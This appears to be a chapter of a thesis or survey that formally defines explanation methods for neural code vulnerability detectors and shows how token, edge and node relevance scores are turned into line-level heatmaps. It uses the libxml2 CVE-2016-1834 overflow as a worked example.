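# Explanation Methods as Heatmaps over Code: the Formal Definition and the Difference between Black-Box and White-Box Methods

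## Code, neural detectors and the decision to be explained

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, usually by giving the program an input that its programmers did not allow for. Static analysis looks for such flaws by examining source code without running it. Static analysers traditionally use rules that experts write by hand. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to detect vulnerabilities from examples. Such a network takes a piece of code, most often a single function, and outputs a probability that the code is vulnerable.

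A neural detector outputs only a single number for a function. An engineer who gets 0.93 for a function of two hundred lines still has to read all of it, and cannot tell whether the network reacted to a real flaw or to something incidental, such as the style of the variable names. Explanation methods narrow the search by scoring each part of the code for how much it contributed to the prediction. These scores, laid over the code, form a heatmap. The possible meaning of a score depends on the network's input and on what the network computes.

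### The detector as a function

Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, define a method for finding vulnerabilities as a function

f : x ↦ P(vuln | x)

where x is the code sample and P(vuln | x) is the probability that it is vulnerable. This function f is the detector. The definition is wide enough to cover tools with no learning in them. Flawfinder, an open-source scanner, looks for the names of C functions with a bad record, such as strcpy, and sorts its hits by risk, which is a coarse stand-in for a probability. Anyone who wonders why Flawfinder flagged a line can look up the rule.

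A neural detector's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights θ, rather than on a rule that can be looked up. Training adjusts the weights until the detector's outputs on labelled examples come close to the labels. The detector outputs a probability, and the user picks a threshold to turn it into a verdict. In *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, Ganz (2023) counts a program as vulnerable if its probability reaches the threshold and as clean otherwise. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms.

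*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) gathered examples from the change histories of four C projects, including the Linux kernel. Where a change fixed a vulnerability, it labelled the function as it stood before the fix as vulnerable. The label covers the whole function and doesn't identify the faulty line, so a detector trained this way can become good at flagging vulnerable functions without ever being trained to locate the vulnerability.

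### Tokens and code graphs

Neural networks work on lists of numbers (vectors), so the code needs converting first. Take three lines of C-like code:

```
n = read_number();
p = malloc(n);
memcpy(p, src, 8);
```

The program takes a number as input, reserves that many bytes of memory and copies eight bytes into them. If the number is smaller than eight, the copy runs past the end of the reserved block.

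The simplest conversion treats code as prose. It cuts the text into tokens (names, keywords, operators, brackets), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors to the network in order. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work with a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Its network reads in both directions, because statements before and after a function call can both affect the call's arguments. VulDeePecker first collects the lines relevant to the arguments of a library call, even if they are not adjacent in the file, and classifies those lines together rather than the whole function.

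The detector LineVul (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) also reads tokens, but it uses a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer relates every token directly to every other token through numbers called attention weights, so the distance between tokens matters less. Fu and Tantithamthavorn started with CodeBERT, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of code, and trained it further on vulnerable and clean functions.

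A code graph makes the relations between parts of a program explicit instead of leaving the network to find them in the text. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, describe the usual kinds:

- The abstract syntax tree records how the grammar of the language breaks the code up. In the second line above, an assignment has two children, the variable p and a call to malloc, and the call has the child n.
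- The control flow graph has an edge from each statement to whatever can run next. For the three lines it is a plain chain. An if statement would make it fork.
- The data flow graph links the places where a variable gets its value to the places that use it. Here n ties the first line to the second, and p ties the second to the third.

The code property graph joins the syntax tree and the control flow graph with a program dependence graph, which records both data dependencies and which conditions decide whether a statement runs. Joining them makes more types of vulnerability detectable. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that patterns over syntax trees alone catch only insecure arguments. Patterns that also use control flow can catch resource leaks and some uses of memory after its release, and adding data flow extends this to most types of vulnerability. The exceptions are race conditions,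 which depend on timing when the program runs, and design errors, which nobody can spot without knowing what the program was for.

### Message passing, worked by hand

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a vector for every node and then lets information travel along the edges. In Devign, the starting vector encodes the node's source text and its type, for instance "assignment". Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, in *Broken Promises*, give one of the simplest layers, due to Kipf and Welling:

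h' = σ(A h W)

The matrix h holds the current node vectors, one row per node. The adjacency matrix A has a nonzero entry wherever two nodes share an edge. It also has diagonal entries, called self-loops, so that each node keeps its own information. Multiplying h by A adds each node's vector to those of its neighbours. The weight matrix W transforms these sums. The nonlinear function σ is then applied to the result; a common choice replaces every negative number with zero.

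Let the three lines above be three nodes in a chain, with edges that work in both directions. Give each node a single number: 1 if the statement brings in data from outside, 0 if not. So h = (1, 0, 0), and

```
    1 1 0
A = 1 1 1
    0 1 1
```

Let W be the single number 0.5. (Real layers also rescale A, so that nodes with many neighbours do not swamp the rest. The arithmetic here leaves that out.)

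| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = read_number() | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = malloc(n) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| memcpy(p, src, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first step, the outside number reaches the malloc node, one edge away. The memcpy node, two edges away, holds 0 until the second step raises it to 0.25. To classify the whole graph, the network can add up the final numbers, which gives a score of 1.25. It can then apply a sigmoid function, which maps the score into the range from 0 to 1 and gives a probability of 0.78.

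The same small network shows the three quantities that some explanation methods read. Training sets the weight, W = 0.5, which then stays the same for every code sample. The activations are the numbers in the last two columns of the table, which the network recomputes for each sample.

A gradient is a rate of change. Raising the first node's starting number from 1 to 1.1 increases the score from 1.25 to 1.375, so the gradient of the score with respect to that input is 1.25. The gradient for the malloc node is higher, at 1.75, only because that node is in the middle of the chain and has two neighbours. Training uses the gradient of the error on labelled examples with respect to each weight, and every update moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Explanation methods don't change the weights and usually take the gradient with respect to the input or an activation.

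Devign and ReVeal, the two graph detectors that recur throughout the literature on explanations, extend this scheme. Both replace the simple σ with a gated unit, whose learned weights control how much of a node's old state is kept at each step. Devign takes a code graph with extra edges for the order of the text, runs six steps and feeds the result through a convolution, a layer that scans for local patterns. ReVeal, from *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), takes the plain code property graph, runs eight steps, adds up the node vectors and passes the sum to a small final network. After eight steps, a node's vector contains information from every node within eight edges. In a short function, that can be most of the graph, which makes it harder to attribute the detector's decision to one part of the code.

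### How good the detectors are, and what has overtaken them

Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared LineVul with seven earlier detectors, including VulDeePecker, Devign and ReVeal. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions found. LineVul scored 0.91 and the others scored between 0.19 and 0.35. The gap is much smaller on the data in *Hunting for Truth*, where LineVul classified 81% of samples correctly, ReVeal 78% and Devign 70%. These results do not contradict each other, because accuracy and F1 are different measures and the datasets differ, but they make it hard to say how large LineVul's lead is.

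High scores also don't show what a detector has learned. Imgrund and colleagues took a vulnerable function from the PHP engine that LineVul had correctly flagged. They rewrote a few constants and changed the layout without altering the function's behaviour or removing its bug. LineVul then classified the function as clean.

General-purpose large language models have since moved well ahead in practical bug-hunting. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA, an automated system from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found 14,090 vulnerabilities in two months by reading the source of 3,915 open-source projects. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar shift in research, from recurrent and graph networks to large pretrained models, and from predicting a label to generating text such as a description of the flaw.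 Such a description is itself an output of the model, so a reader would still need evidence that it matches what drove the verdict before accepting it as the reason.

Older designs are still in use. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) uses LineVul as a baseline. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, built a graph detector that performs almost on par with language models at a hundredth of their size. *Reva* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a language model's internal representations instead of its written answer. It takes about one second per function, and on a standard test set it does as well as or better than agent systems running on the same model, with fewer false alarms. Such a detector fits the definition of f, so the question of which lines of code moved the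 score still applies.

### The running example: CVE-2016-1834

Libxml2 is a C library that reads XML documents, and Apple's operating systems use it, among other software. In 2016 it was found to contain a flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2016-1834. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1834* (2016), an attacker could use a specially made XML document to crash a program or run their own code in it.

The function xmlStrlen measures a string by adding one to an integer counter for every character. On most systems this integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so a longer string overflows the counter and the length comes out negative. A second function, xmlStrncat, appends one string to another. It calls xmlStrlen to get the length of the existing string, allocates a block of memory based on the result, and copies the new text in. If the length is negative, the block is too small and the copy writes outside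 it.

Ganz and colleagues print both functions as one listing in *Hunting for Truth*, and its line numbers are a convenient way to refer to the parts:

| Line | Function | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | xmlStrlen | The counter goes up by one, and overflows |
| 23 | xmlStrncat | The variable size receives the negative length |
| 24–25 | xmlStrncat | The patch adds a check here: if size is negative, stop |
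| 26 | xmlStrncat | The reallocation uses size and reserves too little memory |
| 31 | xmlStrncat | The memory copy (memcpy) crashes |

An explanation could reasonably mark the counter, since everything else goes wrong because of it. The developers also saw it as the source of the problem. In the discussion under pjumde's bug report *heap-buffer-overflow in xmlStrncat* (2016), the developer David Kilzer called the added check a "stop-gap" and named a wider return type for xmlStrlen as the comprehensive fix. The maintainer, Daniel Veillard, refused because the change would have broken existing programs that use the library. So the official patch only makes xmlStrncat stop when the length is negative, according to Jumde's commit message *Bug 763071* (2016).

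Treating the patch as the correct answer therefore means marking lines 24 and 25, whose position was a compromise over compatibility. Those lines do not exist in the vulnerable version, and a heatmap can score only existing code, so it can at best mark the lines next to the missing check, 23 or 26. The crash on line 31 is the easiest candidate to confirm, because running the program exposes it. But the memcpy call there is ordinary, and that line alone does not show why the block was too small.

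The choice of code sample further limits what an explanation can point to. A detector that works function by function gets xmlStrlen and xmlStrncat as two separate inputs. If it flags xmlStrncat, an explanation can't point to the counter in xmlStrlen, because the counter is outside the sample. Within xmlStrncat, an engineer needs to see lines 23 to 31, where the bad value arrives, is not checked, and does damage.

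All of this concerns the bug, but the detector may have reacted to something else. Suppose it flagged xmlStrncat only because calls to memcpy are common among the vulnerable functions in its training data. An accurate heatmap would then mark the memcpy call on line 31, and an engineer would mistake it for an explanation of the overflow. Ganz and colleagues applied three explanation methods to ReVeal on this bug, and the methods marked different lines.

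## An explanation method as a function from code and label to a heatmap

If three explanation methods mark different lines of code for the same verdict, either they measure different things or some of them are wrong. To tell which, we need a definition of what an explanation method takes as input and what it returns. Research on machine learning in security has produced two such definitions, and their differences affect how to read a heatmap.

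### Two definitions

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, start from an input vector x = (x1, …, xd), a neural network N and its prediction f_N(x) = y. An explanation method determines why N selected the label y. It returns a vector

r = (r1, …, rd)

in which each entry gives the relevance of one input dimension to the prediction.

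Ganz and colleagues write an explanation method as

e_f : (x, f(x)) ↦ M

where f is the detector, x the code sample and M a heatmap over x. If f is a graph neural network, M scores nodes and edges.

| Part | Warnecke and colleagues | Ganz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A neural network N | Any vulnerability detector f |
| Input | A vector of d numbers | A piece of code |
| What the method explains | The label y | The output f(x) |
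| Result | One number per input dimension | One score per code location |
| Stated purpose | To determine why N selected y | None |

The difference in the result is larger than it looks. In the version of VulDeePecker that Warnecke and colleagues built, every snippet has 50 tokens and every token becomes 200 numbers, so the input has 10,000 dimensions. Nobody wants to read 10,000 scores, and the published heatmaps show one colour per token. Somebody has to combine the numbers first. The definition by Ganz and colleagues places the scores on code locations from the start, which makes the combining part of the method. (Getting from there to lines of code is a further step.)

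For the gradient, the simplest method that Warnecke and colleagues test, the "label" in the older definition has to mean the score behind the label. The gradient, r_i = ∂y/∂x_i, only makes sense if y is a number that varies smoothly, and a verdict that jumps from "clean" to "vulnerable" at a threshold has a gradient of zero everywhere else.

### Why the detector is a subscript

An invented detector, small enough to check by hand, shows why f appears in e_f. Its code samples contain up to three statements. Let x1 = 1 if the code reads a length from outside, x2 = 1 if it allocates a buffer and x3 = 1 if it copies memory, with 0 for a missing statement. The three-statement detector is

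f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3)

Reading a length and copying memory are both danger signs, and either one alone raises the score to 1. The allocation doesn't affect the score. The three-line program from the previous section, which calls read_number, malloc and memcpy, becomes x = (1, 1, 1). The sum is 2, the minimum caps it at 1, and the detector flags the code.

A second detector, g(x) = x2, flags any code that allocates a buffer, and it also gives (1, 1, 1) a score of 1. A method that received only the code and the prediction would have to return the same heatmap for both detectors. But the heatmaps should differ, because g depends only on the buffer allocation and f depends only on the other two statements. An explanation method therefore also needs the detector, which the subscript identifies, so e_f and e_g are different functions. The subscript does not indicate whether the method runs the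 detector or looks inside it.

Another input, such as (0, 1, 0), would distinguish f from g. But even models that agree on many more inputs can have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations for pairs of models with matching outputs and found that the correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs.

In a related experiment, Warnecke and colleagues trained three substitute networks on the predictions of each of two malware detectors, one for Android applications and one for PDF files. They then applied the same explanation method to the originals and the substitutes. The ten highest-scored features overlapped by about 70% for Android and 55% for PDF. One of the three substitutes for each detector had the same architecture as the original. Some of the mismatch in features may come from differences in output,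 because the substitutes need not match the original on every input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that two networks that give the same output for every possible input should have identical explanations. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they see no reason for the explanation to depend on which weights training found. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) states a stronger assumption that would support this requirement, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

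The definition of e_f doesn't need to assume implementation invariance. That property follows if f stands for a function from inputs to scores, but if f stands for a particular network with particular weights, the heatmap may depend on those weights. Ganz and colleagues use both readings, writing f in the definition and f_θ for a trained model.

Real programs occupy only a few points in the space of possible inputs. For example, max(x1, x3) agrees with the three-statement detector on all eight possible code samples, but at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to no program, the detector gives 1 and max(x1, x3) gives 0.5. A method that feeds such in-between values to the model can return different heatmaps for two detectors that agree on every real program.

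Some explanation methods sample random changes to the input and can return a different heatmap on every run. For these methods, e_f is a function only if the random seed counts among its settings. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes disagreements between runs with the same model, sample and method from disagreements between methods. The conflicting heatmaps for the libxml2 bug are a disagreement between methods, since only e differed.

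### What the label selects

The input f(x) specifies which output to explain. Its value adds no information, because anyone who has f and x can compute it. The graph detectors in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) have two outputs, the probabilities of "vulnerable" and "non-vulnerable", which add up to 1. A user could ask for an explanation of either.

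The choice of label affects the sign of every score, so a heatmap printed without its label is ambiguous. Under the convention of Warnecke and colleagues, a positive score counts towards the prediction and a negative score counts against it. Suppose a detector classifies a function as clean because the function checks the size of a buffer before copying. In an explanation of "clean", the check scores positive and the copy negative. A gradient-based explanation of "vulnerable" reverses both signs, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

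The label in the definition is the detector's prediction, which may be false. If the detector flags a function that has no flaw, the method explains the false alarm just as it would explain a correct detection. Chu and colleagues leave such cases out of their experiments because they consider it unfair to judge an explanation of code that the detector misclassified. This is reasonable when the test compares heatmaps with known flaws, but in daily use a heatmap may help most with false alarms, since it can show an engineer that the detector reacted to something harmless.

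### Sign, scale and baseline

Two explanation methods can give the same code scores of opposite sign. One VulDeePecker sample in Warnecke and colleagues' paper reserves room for 50 wide characters and then copies 100 into it. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, marks the call to wmemset that fills the source buffer as important. LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's outputs on altered copies of the input, scores the same call as evidence against a vulnerability and highlights memmove, which does the copying.

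Scores without a sign hide such conflicts. Ganz and colleagues rescale every heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, so a line that counted against the verdict gets a low score. Suppose three lines score −0.5, 0 and 1, and rescaling maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. The middle line, which had no influence, now scores 0.33, and a reader can no longer tell it from a line that had some influence. Rescaling does preserve the order of the lines, which is enough for Ganz and colleagues because they only pick the ten highest.

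The size of a score means little without a rule that fixes the scale. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the scores to add up to a difference between two outputs:

r1 + … + rd = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x′ is the baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of whatever the detector reacts to. If f(x) = 0.93 and f(x′) = 0.03, the scores add up to 0.90, and a line with a score of 0.45 accounts for half of that. Sundararajan and colleagues call this rule completeness. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label. Without a rule like this, a score of 0.4 may mean different things in different functions.

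Sundararajan and colleagues include the baseline x′ in their definition, A_F(x, x′), where F is the network. They argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. In their work on DNA, they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

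Code has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. Replacing every token with zeros gives an input that is not a program. An engineer might prefer the patched function as a baseline, since the scores would then show how the flawed version differs from the fixed one. But the patched xmlStrncat has two more lines than the vulnerable one, so the inputs don't match entry by entry.

The choice of baseline can change the whole heatmap. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the three-statement detector's score rises from 0 to 1, so the heatmap's scores for (1, 1, 1) must add up to 1. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), a program that already reads a length, the detector's score starts at 1 and stays there, so the heatmap's scores must add up to 0.

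*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each score from integrated gradients into two factors: the distance between the input and the baseline, and the accumulated gradient. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the distance is zero and so is the score, however heavily the model relies on that feature. So with (1, 0, 0) as the baseline, x1 gets a score of zero.

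Neither r nor e_f includes the baseline, so it must be one of the settings of e. Two people who run integrated gradients with different baselines are therefore, strictly speaking, using two explanation methods. The baseline can also be implicit. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying the gradient by the input is equivalent to using a baseline of all zeros. They see the plain gradient's lack of a baseline as a limitation, because the gradient describes only how the output behaves near the given input.

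### No condition of correctness

The definition of e_f specifies the input and output, but it doesn't require the heatmap to be right. A procedure that ignores the detector and gives every line a random score, or the same score, meets the definition because its output is a vector r of the required form. Warnecke and colleagues do say that a method "determines why" the network chose its label, which suggests that they meant to exclude random scores, but their definition includes no test for this.

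There is a good reason to leave correctness out. Checking it would take an independent record of why the detector reached its verdict, and anyone with such a record would not need an explanation method. Ganz and colleagues therefore define quality separately, through criteria that map an explanation method to a number. A random heatmap can then enter the same comparison as every other method and serve as a control. (Researchers also call this control a "baseline", which has nothing to do with the input x′.)

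*Hunting for Truth* tests explanation methods by using the lines they highlight as targets for a directed fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs and steers the program towards chosen lines. Ganz and colleagues measured how many of the explored execution paths ended in a crash. Their control picks random lines from functions known to contain bugs, which gives it an advantage. On Libming, a library for Flash files, with Devign as the detector, they report that random lines beat both SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and PGExplainer, which trains a second network to select edges. The growth rates they fitted to the same experiment are slightly lower for random lines, at 1.98 against 2.14 and 2.00. By either measure, the two methods gained little over chance in this experiment.

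A second criterion, how often the highlighted lines ran on the way to a crash, separates the methods better. Random lines scored 8.2%. GradCAM, which uses the network's activations, scored 9.3%, and GNNExplainer, which searches for the edges that preserve the prediction, scored 15.5%. GradCAM's heatmaps look as convincing as GNNExplainer's, so readers can't tell from their appearance how close they are to chance.

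A heatmap can be worse than random scores. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes a test in which the true importance of each feature is known, and compares the true ranking with a random one and with its own inverse, which is the worst possible estimate. For the three-statement detector, a heatmap that puts all its weight on the allocation would be as bad as the inverted ranking, and it would still satisfy the definition.

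### Subgraphs, counterfactuals and prose

Some explanations have no graded scores. In *Coca*, Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as the set of statements most relevant to the model's decision. Such a set fits the definition of a heatmap if each selected statement gets a score of 1 and the rest get 0. The selected statements have no order, so an engineer with ten marked lines doesn't know which to read first.

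A set can also have a property that none of its members has alone. Cao and colleagues distinguish factual reasoning, which looks for a part of the graph that is sufficient to keep the prediction, from counterfactual reasoning, which looks for a part whose removal changes it. For the three-statement detector at (1, 1, 1), with statements as the removable parts, the smallest sufficient sets are {x1} and {x3}. The smallest set whose removal changes the verdict is {x1, x3}, because either statement on its own keeps the score at 1. As heatmaps, these three sets are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each is accurate for the kind of reasoning that produced it, but a reader who sees only (1, 0, 0) cannot tell whether the copy is irrelevant or redundant. *Coca* looks for a small set that meets both conditions, which here would be {x1, x3}.

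Chu and colleagues built a purely counterfactual method, CFExplainer. It looks for the smallest change to a code graph that turns the verdict from "vulnerable" to "non-vulnerable":

minimise d(G̃, G), subject to label(G̃) ≠ label(G)

G is the original graph, G̃ is the changed one, and d is the distance between them, for example the number of removed edges. Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values step by step, balancing making the original label less probable against keeping the graph close to the original. By default, it then removes the eight edges with the lowest values, and these edges form the explanation. A low mask value therefore marks an important edge, so displaying the mask directly as a heatmap would reverse the order of importance.

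Chu and colleagues motivate the method with a flaw in FFmpeg, an audio and video library. The program accepts a negative chunk size from a server, uses it to calculate the size of a write, and overflows a buffer. In their illustration, a factual explanation highlights the operations that write to the buffer. The smallest change removes a single edge, the flow of the chunk size into the calculation. This edge is closer to the cause of the overflow than the write operations are.

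CFExplainer's output fits the form of e_f, with a 1 for each removed edge and a 0 for the others, but it is less clear whether it explains the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues discuss a similar search in the context of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a network. They argue that the smallest label-changing modification shows which features to modify but not why x received the label y. The three-statement detector partly supports their argument. The set {x1, x3} correctly identifies the statements that would have to be removed to change the label, but it doesn't show that either one alone would have been enough for the verdict.

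Other counterfactuals can't be expressed as heatmaps at all. The libxml2 patch inserts a check, and neither a heatmap nor CFExplainer's mask, which can only remove edges, can represent an insertion.

A prose explanation is even less like a heatmap. A language model might write that the memcpy in xmlStrncat can run past its buffer because size may be negative. The "because" connects line 23 to line 31. Marking both lines would turn the sentence into a heatmap, but would lose the reason that connects them.

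*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), a study of language tasks rather than code, describes two ways for models to produce free-text rationales. A model can generate the label and the rationale together, or a pipeline can write the rationale first and then predict the label with a separate model. In both cases, the system that makes the prediction also writes the rationale, and no separate method e examines a finished detector.

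An engineer could also give an unrelated language model some code and LineVul's verdict on it, and ask for the reason. That model would receive only the pair (x, f(x)). Given (1, 1, 1) and a score of 1, it could not determine whether the score came from f or g. Even a very good description of the bug would be about the code rather than the detector.

### A fair heatmap for the three-statement detector

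At (1, 1, 1), removing any single statement leaves the three-statement detector's score at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use an almost identical network with two inputs to illustrate saturation. Once the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, the output stops responding, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Yet without both danger signs the score would be 0, so they must account for it somehow. Several heatmaps have a claim to being fair:

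| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Removing any one statement changes nothing | It leaves the verdict unexplained |
| 1, 0, 0 | One statement is enough for the verdict | x3 plays the same role as x1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | Each danger sign is enough alone | The scores add up to 2, but the output rose by only 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | The two signs share the rise equally | Either sign alone would give the full score, not half |

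Sundararajan and colleagues propose conditions that narrow the choice. An input that the function doesn't depend on should get zero, so x2 gets zero. Two inputs that can swap places without changing the function should get equal scores if they have equal values and equal baselines, which excludes (1, 0, 0). Completeness against the baseline (0, 0, 0) requires the scores to sum to 1. Only (0.5, 0, 0.5) meets all three conditions. An engineer could still misread these scores by assuming that removing the copy would halve the function's output, when the output would stay at 1.

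These conditions don't always lead to a single answer. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value, which determines the output. A method from economics, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each of them half. Both methods satisfy the conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

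## From tokens and graph nodes to lines of code

The three-statement detector has one input per statement, so an explanation method scores its statements directly. Real detectors take in embedding vectors or code graphs, so the method scores individual numbers within a vector, tokens, nodes or edges. Someone then has to convert these scores into scores for lines. Every step of the conversion involves a choice, and a different choice can change which line scores highest, even with the same detector and explanation method.

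### Adding up embeddings and tokens

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it, and a gradient-based method gives every number in that vector its own score. The simplest way to get one score per token is to add these up. Suppose embeddings had three dimensions instead of VulDeePecker's 200:

| Token | Scores by dimension | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy | 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
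| n | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The plain sum ranks n first, while the sum of absolute values ranks memcpy first. The plain sum preserves completeness, meaning that if the per-dimension scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so do the per-token scores. The sum of absolute values shows how much a token mattered in either direction, but loses the sign.

The next step is from tokens to lines. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, use another sum,

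r_l = r_l,1 + … + r_l,N

where N is the number of tokens in line l and r_l,i is the score of its i-th token. Fu and Tantithamthavorn do the same for LineVul with attention scores. They add up each token's scores over the model's 12 layers, split the function at the newline characters, add up the scores within each line and sort the lines by the result.

A token's attention score has to come from the weights that point towards it. Within one attention calculation, the weights from a token to all tokens always add up to 1, so using that total would give every token the same score and rank lines by length.

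Even then, long lines have an advantage. Attention weights are never negative, so extra tokens can only raise a line's total. LineVul's tokeniser also splits rare names into pieces. The function name unPremulSkImageToPremul becomes eight tokens, while the common word Image stays whole. A line can therefore score higher because it contains an unusual name. Averaging the token scores instead of adding them favours short lines. A line containing only a closing brace with a score of 0.3 would rank above a line of ten tokens with scores of 0.2 each, although the second line's sum is 2.0.

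Adding up token scores to get a line score can also hide a disagreement between methods. Warnecke and colleagues print a VulDeePecker sample that contains the line `c = split(arg[i], "=", &n)`. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, gives `i` and `n` positive scores, while LIME gives both negative scores. After summing, each method has one score for the line, and the two scores may be close if the other tokens' scores offset the difference.

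### Placeholders and missing code

VulDeePecker replaces names and constants with placeholders before the network receives the code. Variables become VAR0 and VAR1, functions become FUN0, and numbers become INT0 and INT1. In the sample that copies 100 wide characters into room for 50, INT0 stands for 50 where the program allocates the buffer and for 100 in the copy. The flaw is that 100 is more than 50, but the network receives neither number. An engineer who views the scores over the original source sees a highlighted "100" and may conclude that the detector compared the sizes. Warnecke and colleagues warn that this reading is misleading.

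The 50-token limit removes more. Only the placeholder for the number, a bracket and a semicolon remain from the line `data = new wchar_t[50];`, and the line before it disappears. Transformers have the same problem, though their limit is higher. In the test by Pintore and colleagues, 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions did not fit into the 510 tokens available, and a flaw in the part that was cut off cannot get a score.

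Filling the gap with zeros gives the same score to lines the detector never received and lines that had no influence. If the heatmap contains negative scores, a missing line also ranks above every line that counted against the verdict.

Warnecke and colleagues also found many semicolons, brackets and equality signs among the highlighted tokens. They take this as a sign that VulDeePecker overfitted to peculiarities of its training examples. This evidence is lost when the token scores are summed for each line, because an engineer who sees a highlighted line containing a memmove call cannot tell that the score came from the brackets.

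### From edges to nodes

Explanation methods for graph networks score different kinds of units. Of the methods that *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, GradCAM scores nodes, and GNN-LRP scores walks, which are the routes that information takes along several edges. GNNExplainer can also score the features of a node, but *Beyond Fidelity* omits these scores because a single dimension of a word vector has no meaning of its own.

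In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues bring everything to the level of nodes. For SmoothGrad and GradCAM, they aggregate the feature vector of each node. For GNNExplainer, they give a node the harmonic mean of the scores w1, …, wn of its adjacent edges:

s = n / (1/w1 + … + 1/wn)

A node with two edges that score 0.8 and 0.2 gets a harmonic mean of 2 / (1.25 + 5) = 0.32, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value, so one unimportant edge is enough to give a node a low score.

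In their 2021 study, Ganz and colleagues used the same formula in the opposite direction, to get edge scores from node scores. They reasoned that an edge is important only if the nodes at both ends are similarly important. This makes sense for an edge, which has exactly two ends, but a node in a code graph can have many edges, and the same reasoning would require nearly all of them to matter for the node to be important.

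A memcpy node with one data flow edge that scores 0.9 and four syntax edges that score 0.1 each would have a harmonic mean of 0.12. A variable with a single edge that scores 0.3 would have a mean of 0.3 and rank above it. If each node took the score of its highest-scoring edge instead, memcpy would rank first, with 0.9 against 0.3. For a buffer overflow, the second ranking seems more useful, since the size that arrives along one data flow edge may be the whole problem.

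A conversion can also make a method perform worse for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021), which introduced the graph-based detector IVDetect, compares GNNExplainer with attention weights. Where several paths connect two nodes, the attention version averages the weights over the paths to get one weight per edge. The paper gives this averaging as a reason why attention might be less precise.

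### From nodes to lines, and the pull of the root

The last step is easy if every node in the graph is a statement, as in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations*. According to *LineVD* (2022), any explanation method for graph networks then scores statements directly, although it was still unclear whether this is the best way to locate a flaw.

Devign and ReVeal use graphs that include the syntax tree, whose nodes range from a single variable to the whole function. Ganz and colleagues label each node with the first and last line of the code it covers. They go through the tree from the root to the leaves and add each node's score to every line it spans. A statement inside a loop therefore receives its own score plus those of the loop and the function.

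This procedure gives a lot of weight to nodes near the top of the tree, which already tend to score high. In the 2021 study, the root nodes received the largest share of relevance with both graph-specific and general methods. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which carries information from the lower nodes up to the root.

They removed the root nodes to test whether the detectors depended on them. Accuracy fell by 8% for a detector of Java vulnerabilities and by 5% for ReVeal, but did not fall for Devign. They concluded that the focus on the top nodes comes from the explanations rather than the models. The evidence is suggestive at best. Their version of Devign was right only 56% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. And if the root mostly repeats information from the nodes below it, that information is still available after the root is removed, even to a detector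 that does use the root.

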